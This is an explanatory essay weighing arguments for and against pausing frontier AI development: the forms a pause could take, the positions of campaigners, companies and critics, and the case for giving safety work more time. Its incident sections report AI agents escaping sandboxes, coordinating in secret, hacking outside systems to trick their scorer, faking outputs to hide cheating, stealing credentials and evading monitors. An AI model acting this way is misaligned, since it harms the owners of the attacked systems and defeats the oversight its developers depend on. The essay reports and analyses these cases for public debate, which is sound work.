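# Arguments for and against pausing frontier AI research

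## What would it mean to pause frontier AI research?

A pause on frontier AI research is a temporary halt to making the most capable general-purpose AI models more capable. "Frontier AI" covers those models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the research that produces their successors. The public argument began in March 2023, when thousands of researchers and business people signed an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month halt, and it grew in 2026 as the heads of leading AI companies joined it. People use "pause" for several quite different proposals. Each would interrupt the development of a frontier model at a different point, so telling them apart requires knowing roughly how companies build one.

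### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training program sets the weights by adjusting them each time the model makes a mistake, over an enormous number of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pretraining, the model then processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers prepare the base model for use by training it on selected examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises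 bad ones. Finally, they connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, content filters, or tools for browsing the web and running programs. A model with such tools can work as an "agent", which pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision.

A company can use a new model internally before releasing it, for instance to write code and run experiments for the next model. Outsiders usually know little about this use. The company may release the model later or not at all. Most companies sell access to a model that stays on their own computers. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them.

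Data, computing power and algorithms all drive AI progress, and the difference between the last two matters a good deal for a pause. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations, and compute for the largest models was growing about fivefold a year. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. If both trends hold, together they are equivalent to multiplying compute by ten to thirty every year with no change in methods.

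A limit on training compute alone would still let AI systems improve, because better methods get more out of the same compute. Suppose a law held every training run to 10²⁶ operations while research on methods continued. If past trends held, a permitted run after two years would achieve what would have taken between 4 and 36 times as many operations at the start. The limit could also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need large models to test new methods. In *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, the blogger Scott Alexander thought a six-month pause would slow that progress only very slightly. Since early 2025, a growing part of the gains has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, and a halt to pretraining would still allow both.

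### The dangers behind the proposals

Most proposals for a pause start from a worry about alignment, making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Training rewards what developers can measure, which may differ from what they want. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In an incident earlier that year involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

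A more serious possibility is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence published before December 2025, found that AI systems at that time were not capable enough to pose this risk but were improving in relevant abilities. The greatest worry is about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks.

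Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, in the extreme case without human involvement. Amodei writes that it has begun across the industry and has been the main cause of much faster progress since about the summer of 2026. The term is broad, and in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) distinguishes "strong recursion", a runaway process whose possibility is still disputed, from a weaker kind in which AI only helps researchers work faster. Leicht thinks even the weaker kind could move too fast for the institutions that have to respond to it, which would be a reason to slow down.

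### Five choices in any proposal

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) uses "capability restraint" as a general term for steering or holding back AI development when safety requires it. A concrete proposal for a pause has to specify which work stops, who has to stop, what triggers the pause, how long it lasts and what ends it.

A pause may be quite narrow. Most participants in the 2023 debate had in mind a ban on models trained with more compute than some threshold, such as that of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Work on smaller models and new uses of existing ones could continue, perhaps under a regulator. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, allows for a narrow pause, in which a company stops only its frontier training runs, or a wide one, in which it also stops small-scale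 research aimed at better capabilities. The wide version covers algorithmic research, which a compute threshold leaves unrestricted, but Carlsmith points out that restrictions on such research are hard to verify.

Other proposals target the use of AI in AI research. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) weigh a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research against rules on which models may do that research. One such rule, a "freeze", would bar all models above a set level of capability from AI research. Another would impose a waiting period on each new model. A government could also block the release of new models. Leicht expects politicians who lack a better plan to resort to blunt measures of this sort. A ban on release would keep a new model away from criminals, but unless it also covered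 internal use, the company could still use the model to build the next one.

Carlsmith distinguishes individual from collective restraint. A single company or country that is ahead can "burn a lead", slowing down for as long as its lead lasts and spending the time on safety. It can also drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. Collective restraint binds several developers at once. A moratorium is a collective pause imposed by law or agreement. If an American law stopped every American company, the restraint would be collective among those companies, but the United States would still be acting unilaterally.

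Some proposals would start a pause at once, while others would wait for a trigger. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander describes a "surgical pause", which would begin just before AI becomes dangerous, because researchers learn more about alignment from advanced models than from weak ones. Alexander concedes that nobody may recognise that moment. A conditional pause tries to address this problem by having the developer commit in advance to stop if a stated danger sign appears or a safeguard is missing. Irving uses "conditional" in another sense, for a pause by one company that ends if other companies do not follow.

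The length of a pause often depends on what ends it. A pause can end on a set date, after which developers resume whether or not anyone has learned anything. It can also last until a regulator exists, until a negotiation succeeds or fails, or until developers meet a safety standard. That standard might require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Carlsmith proposes that companies make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that a neutral third party certify them. Carlsmith also doubts that a single pause followed by unrestricted development is the right model, and prefers restraint that applies again at each new level of capability, with a realistic way to earn permission for the next step.

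The table compares four proposals on these choices. The six-month halt comes from the 2023 letter, and signatories of a 2025 statement on superintelligence called for the prohibition.

| Proposal | What stops | Who stops | Trigger | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month halt | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI companies | None: starts at once | At least six months | The end of the period |
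| Conditional pause | Whatever the commitment names: training, internal use or release | One company, or all that make the commitment | A stated danger sign or a missing safeguard | As long as the problem lasts | Evidence that the problem is solved |
| Pacing | Nothing completely: capabilities grow more slowly | One company first, then democracies, then other countries | Progress that outruns safety work | Open | No fixed end: the pace can change |
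| Prohibition | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | None: starts at once | No end date | Broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and public support |

Pacing is the least clearly defined of the four. Amodei says it means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm it, without halting model training or technical progress. Leicht, who favours preparing for pacing, complains that "no one knows what that means" and lists three possibilities: limits on inputs such as compute, safety gates that a developer must pass before going further, and limits on the speed of progress.

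A safety gate that no company can yet pass is in effect a conditional pause, because it stops development until one of them passes. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is also a conditional pause, though he gives no test for when the condition holds.

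### One objection, two proposals

The most common objection to any of these proposals is that China would not stop. The strength of this objection depends almost entirely on who is supposed to pause. In Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (March 2026), a supporter proposes that the United States negotiate a pause with China that both sides could check and enforce. The opponent answers that America cannot pause unilaterally, because China would race ahead. The supporter explains that the pause would be mutual, but the opponent keeps repeating the same objection in new words.

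The opponent's argument assumes that China would keep training models while America stopped, so it does not apply to a mutual pause that both countries keep. To extend the argument to a mutual pause, the opponent would have to show that China would refuse to sign, or would sign and then cheat. The supporter accepts both as real difficulties and offers to discuss them. Other objections do not depend on who pauses. For example, if a pause would cause deaths by delaying new medicines, a mutual pause would do so too. The supporter also corrects a mistake about what would stop. The pause in the dialogue would slow the training of new models, but people would go on using existing chatbots.

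Alexander, who favours a mutual pause, caricatures the debate using an invented opponent who never makes a good argument, but he supports his main point with statements from real campaigners. Pause AI, the largest activist group on the issue, asks mainly for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, writes that the aim is not for one country to stop alone and fall behind. David Krueger, who gave the keynote speech at protests for a pause, describes company leaders agreeing first, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world.

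The dialogue also includes the claim that "almost nobody" wants a unilateral pause, but this was out of date by November 2026. By then Alexander was arguing against a growing number of people who did want one, and he called their position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the definition, under which companies worried about alignment must stop, their employees should quit, and countries with the same worry should restrict AI, whatever their rivals do. Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, defends moderate versions of SURA. Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*).

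The objection about China is fair against SURA as Alexander defines it, because the position includes no plan for rivals who keep going. It is only partly fair against other unilateral proposals. In Irving's version, the company moves its researchers to alignment and product work during the pause, and resumes training if nobody follows. The forecasting group AI Futures Project combines the two approaches. Its researcher Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating hard for an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, development would resume, as slowly as it could without losing to China. Under that plan, the objection applies to the months before the talks succeed or fail, and its strength depends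 on how large the American lead is when the pause begins.

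## Who wants a pause, who wants a slower pace, and who wants neither?

In 2023 campaigners asked AI companies to halt for six months, but the companies carried on. By late 2026 the organisers of that appeal wanted a prohibition with no end date, while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were saying that AI progress would have to be paced.

### The 2023 letter and the debate about it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the companies did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories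 and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the request did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market.

More than 31,000 people signed the open letter calling for a pause. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to The Decoder. They warned of dangers ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control of civilisation. They also quoted OpenAI, which had recently written that leading developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models, and said that this point had come. OpenAI's idea, later called pacing,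 was in circulation three years before the companies took it up.

The letter did not lead to a halt. According to the Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, governments paid more attention to AI afterward, but companies kept accelerating and invested heavily in infrastructure.

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate about pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Almost everyone who took part thought that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and many had signed the letter. But Alexander's *Pause For Thought* reports that the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month halt. Alexander thinks this is because the letter was a compromise, which people signed to show support for one or another of the stronger positions behind it. Most participants also expected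 companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, in which case the halt would have stopped very little.

The participants' proposals differed widely. David Manheim and Thomas Larsen wanted a regulator with power over frontier models, and Manheim wanted development paused until it existed. An anonymous researcher at a large AI company argued for conditional pauses. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has warned of extinction from AI for over two decades, defended a total stop. Holly Elmore, who was already leading protests outside Meta's office in San Francisco, urged the others to take the case to the public. Matthew Barnett feared that a pause might never end, and would consider only a licensing system. Quintin Pope worried most about AI concentrating power, and opposed rules that would leave it with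 a few supposedly safe companies.

Nora Belrose opposed any pause. Belrose (2023) argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that governments would never agree on an effective worldwide pause, and that the institutions needed to enforce one would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. A pause covering only some countries, which governments might actually adopt, would in Belrose's view weaken alignment research, push AI work into less careful hands and lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended.

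Manheim thought afterwards that the participants disagreed mainly about predictions and hardly at all about values. Those who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and most of those who expected it to go badly were open to evidence that a particular system was safe. He was also surprised that some people thought AI systems would turn out aligned without any enforced safety measures. If Manheim was right, new evidence about alignment should change people's positions, and at least one contributor did later take a different position. Aaron Scher wrote a post for the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* titled "It's not obvious that getting dangerous AI later is better". Two years later he was the first author of MIRI's draft treaty to stop the development of superintelligence.

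### From a halt to a prohibition

FLI's next large appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence of 22 October 2025, calls for an open-ended prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would end only when there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supported building it. The one-sentence statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how much public support is enough.

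The call to halt the development of superintelligent AI had over 800 signatories at its launch, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and FLI's own count later passed 134,000. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) lists signatories who rarely sign the same document: the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry.

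The signatories did not all read the sentence the same way. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. Stuart Russell, who signed both documents, said the new one was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures before anyone builds a technology that might cause human extinction. The disagreement is mainly about how soon the conditions will be met. The sentence amounts to a ban for someone who expects scientists never to agree on a safe method, but only to a safety requirement for someone who thinks they could agree within a few years.

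The 2025 statement is narrower than the 2023 letter in one respect. The letter would have stopped the training of any model above GPT-4's level, whatever its purpose. FLI presented the statement as compatible with fast progress on controllable AI tools for health, energy and education, and several signatories made the same distinction. A company could therefore accept the prohibition and keep training better models, as long as they stayed short of superintelligence. The statement gives developers no way to tell where that line is.

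### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI had just disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which began when two of its models broke out of a test environment. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that society might need the option to buy time, but that competition puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone.

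The AI workers asked the US government to support work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). He said they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

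A copy of the list saved on the first day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). By 2 August the number had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Shortly after the launch, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz quotes his figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026).

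| Employer | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google figure is probably too high as a measure of opinion at Google DeepMind, because the employee count seems to cover only DeepMind, while the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. Some signatories were recruiters or sales staff rather than researchers. So the great majority of employees had not signed when Trask counted, although a person who has not signed after a day or two may not have seen the statement.

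Support was much broader among senior people. Dario Amodei signed as head of Anthropic, along with several of its other founders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence had signed by August. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the statement's wording.

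The statement asks only for preparation, so people who disagreed about what should happen next could sign it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. A third OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy and has many followers who want AI to go faster, was against stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of support for a pause.

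Mowshowitz considered this vagueness a strength and called the statement the most important open letter in years. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, found it "decent by the standards of 2024" but too mild for 2026. Soares thought it strange to open by saying that a better future with AI "is not guaranteed" when experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation. Soares wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

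### Campaigners and forecasters in late 2026

MIRI wants an international treaty to prohibit dangerous advances in AI capability. Its *Summary* (2026) of the proposal, published in May, states that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would still let people use today's safe applications. The prohibition would last until development could continue without the risk of extinction, war or large-scale misuse. MIRI's leaders still supported this aim in September 2026 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), which reviewed the first year of the book in which Yudkowsky and Soares had made their case to the public.

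ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies lawmakers, has a similar goal but focuses more on political pressure than on treaty design. In a February podcast, *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence (with Andrea Miotti)* (2026), its founder, Andrea Miotti, argued for a worldwide ban on AI systems that can outsmart and overpower humans. Miotti repeated the demand on 23 September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) and urged governments to act without waiting "for another warning shot".

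A day later, after world leaders at the United Nations had called for restraint in the race to superintelligence, FLI's Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions to match the urgency. In 2023 FLI had proposed a short halt that the companies could have carried out themselves, but it now supported a prohibition that only governments could enforce.

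Pause AI, an activist group that was already organising protests in 2023, asks for an international pause under a treaty. Its demand falls between FLI's two appeals because it would stop the training of frontier models in general, as the letter would have, but through governments and for as long as necessary.

The AI Futures Project agrees with the companies more about methods than about timing. It wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. This plan is based on a judgement about how long safety will take. Lifland writes that many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. He therefore doubts that an American slowdown could be enough and objects that Amodei's essay of November 2026 hardly mentions international coordination. He supports several of Amodei's proposals for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators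 who work inside the companies, but the two disagree about whether those measures can be enough while development continues.

### The companies

Anthropic's public position shifted the most during 2026. In a June post quoted in BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026), the company wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that society and alignment research could keep up. It also warned that a slowdown that only let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Amodei's first essay on pacing followed in the autumn.

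His second essay, in November, rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Amodei is still convinced that the industry has to slow down at the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". The essay proposes laws for this and announces first steps by Anthropic alone, including a six-week delay to one training run. Anthropic's June post had described a temporary pause as an option worth having, whereas Amodei now called pausing undesirable. The emphasis has clearly changed, though the two statements are compatible if the option is for an emergency that he does not think has arrived.

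OpenAI's position is similar, though its statements are less specific about when to slow down. In a plan that Gizmodo reported in June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Pachocki predicted that AI research done by AI would come to determine the pace of progress, and they named an automated AI researcher as one of the company's big goals. A month later OpenAI endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" and said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

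By September, Pachocki had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The same report states that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had also shut down and locked away the unreleased model involved. OpenAI is therefore one of the few developers known to have stopped frontier work over a safety problem, which is in substance a narrow conditional pause. It still released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, a few days before Axios published its report.

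At Google DeepMind, the clearest statements come from individual employees. Neel Nanda, who leads research there on how models work internally, thought it "obviously good" to have the option of a coordinated change of pace. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on safety, supported the option because researchers can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Anca Dragan, who heads the company's safety and alignment work, also signed. An employee's signature does not commit the company, however, and the day after the launch Mowshowitz counted only OpenAI and Anthropic as corporate endorsers.

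This applies even more to Microsoft. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) lists Microsoft among the signatories' employers, along with Amazon, xAI and Mistral. On the first day, almost all the signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, and very few worked at Microsoft.

### The opponents

People who want neither a pause nor a slower pace have different reasons. Some expect AI to bring such large benefits that any delay is harmful. The investor Marc Andreessen gave the best-known version of this view in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. People who hold this view often call themselves accelerationists. When "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, some critics objected even to preparing for a slowdown, because they saw any international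 mechanism for slowing AI as a step towards tyranny. Mowshowitz, who reports the objection, thinks these critics ignored the difference between creating the option to slow down and using it.

Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier models. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He accepts that AI needs to be safe, but he thinks developers make a technology safe by working on it in the open, where others can examine it. He does not think the public should have to trust a few companies that call it too dangerous for anyone else. His argument is against restricting who may build AI. It applies to a slower pace as much as to a pause if the restrictions favour companies already at the frontier.

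The US government's position has been harder to classify since the middle of 2026. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that the future of AI would be won by building, not by worrying about safety. The administration has since intervened in the release of frontier models. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns led OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. In the autumn the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and published an Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Amodei, recommends that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. The administration has been willing to hold back particular products, but none of these measures limits how fast a company may develop its next model.

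Other opponents doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They think humans can stay in control without drastic measures, and would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than restrict who can develop AI. In September 2026 the news site Zeteo paired an essay by Soares (2026), *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, with one by the technology critic Paris Marx, who is sceptical of warnings that AI could end humanity.

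Some people who are sceptical that AI will cause extinction still want AI companies regulated. The 2023 letter's first reference was to a paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The four replied within days that the letter had directed attention to imaginary future minds and away from harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. They wanted regulation that would force companies to document their systems and answer for the results. Such rules could slow some companies down, but they are meant to change what companies build and who bears the consequences, whatever the pace of development.

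## Why might safety research need more time, and could it use it?

Almost everyone who wants a pause or a slower pace, from street campaigners to Amodei, relies on some version of the same argument about time:

1. AI capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to align AI systems and to check the result.
2. Once AI systems are capable enough, a failure of alignment could be irreversible.
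3. The research that would prevent such a failure takes time.
4. More time before AI systems become that capable would therefore lower the risk.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that at every stage of development, people need enough time to make sure the next generation of AI will not destroy humanity. Opponents of slowing down can deny that any realistic path leads to such a disaster. But if they admit that humanity would survive some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, and still reject it, Carlsmith thinks their position in those scenarios amounts to "our plan is to die".

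The conclusion also depends on researchers making real progress in the time they gained, an assumption missing from the list. People who take the danger seriously but oppose an early pause often dispute that assumption.

### Are capabilities outrunning alignment?

The fullest evidence comes from the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. Each AI agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer that should have cut it off from the internet and from the other agents. Agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal service, then reached the internet, and finally broke into servers at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this behavior came mainly from agents stuck on the 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved.

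METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, describes a hack that agents coordinated over several days in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members investigated the hack with a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used a message board and 700 joined the attack, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) puts the traffic at more than 70,000 messages and files.

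The most common reason the agents gave for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Most had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve the agents' results.

OpenAI's monitoring lagged well behind these events. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp how significant this was. Staff rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the attack came on 19 July. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that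 training had reinforced attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems, which became more common as the run went on.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, describes badly misjudging the scale of the attack. Cotra had expected a few separate breakouts, or perhaps one agent that had started several others, and calls what the investigators found a major warning shot that might be the last. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot", and accepts that it may need to pace capabilities to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks.

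However, the inquiry covered only the agents' behaviour, almost entirely within one week, and did not judge whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks and weaker safeguards than its public products have, so the incident is weak evidence about ordinary use. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. More than 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained outputs that agents had faked while looking for ways to hide their cheating, but the fakes were tests and easy to notice. These findings are better evidence that the models pursue a score by any available means than that they plan to take control.

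Anthropic's incidents involved far fewer agents, but they reveal more about how hard it is to check a model. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but the test environment was set up wrongly and gave them access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database.

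In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation, but it later admitted relying too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the target was real, the model generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. A newer monitor, an AI model that reads another model's reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it concluded from the reasoning that the targets were simulated.

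*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a paper for the UK AI Security Institute, found that frontier models are getting harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute had expected.

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took the action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. Still, this is a large improvement within one company's models, and Anthropic has some evidence that extra alignment training contributed to it. Alignment can therefore be making real progress even if capabilities are growing faster. It is hard to prove that they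 are growing faster, because nobody has a common scale for comparing the two.

A speed-up in AI research would widen the gap, which is one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. His evidence is mostly what he and others see inside the companies, which outsiders cannot easily check. Such impressions can be badly wrong. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved too much since then for that result to show the size of the effect now, but it is a good reason to want measurements. Faster coding also only partly speeds up research, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Forecasts from before the reported speed-up were more cautious. Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI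 research ranged from 2028 to 2033.

### Could a failure be irreversible?

None of the 2026 incidents came close to being irreversible. Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that is just as misaligned but more capable might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People could recover even from that, so the incidents do not prove that a failure would be permanent.

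The case for irreversibility is mainly theoretical. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive the economic shocks, wars and engineered diseases that advanced AI might bring. They make an exception for AI systems capable enough to take power from people permanently, because nobody could then correct the mistake. Engineers normally make a technology safe by learning from its failures, but people might be unable to recover from the first serious failure of such a system. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents put the chance below 10%, but few industries would accept even a 5% chance of killing everyone.

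The likelihood of such a failure may depend on how suddenly capabilities grow. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* concedes that a sudden jump would be very dangerous and attributes almost all the risk of catastrophe from misalignment to that possibility. Belrose expected gradual progress instead, with each AI system only modestly more powerful than the last and developers able to use well-tested systems to help align the next. If Amodei is right about the speed-up, gradual progress is less likely than it seemed in 2023.

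Other critics think AI will not be capable of such a catastrophe soon, if ever. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the danger comes from how much power a machine has, and that people decide how much to give it. They argue that an AI system that took its instructions to a destructive extreme would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with an important one. They expect audits, monitoring, strict limits on what a program can access and other familiar methods to keep advanced AI under control. They also think slow adoption already gives society the time that campaigners want from a pause.

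The 2026 incidents partly support this view. Anthropic believes its own would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated, which is an ordinary security measure. But the OpenAI agents worked in sandboxes and escaped through several previously unknown security flaws. Nobody had decided to give them access to Hugging Face. Slow adoption in hospitals or law firms also does little to limit what happens inside an AI company, which puts new models to use immediately.

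Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and led AI research at Meta for many years, considers the worry premature. In 2024 he wrote that people should have at least the hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before worrying about how to control superintelligent AI. He compared this to demanding, in 1925, ways to control aircraft that would carry hundreds of passengers across the ocean at nearly the speed of sound. Engineers made jet aircraft safe over decades as they built them, and he expects AI to be made safe the same way.

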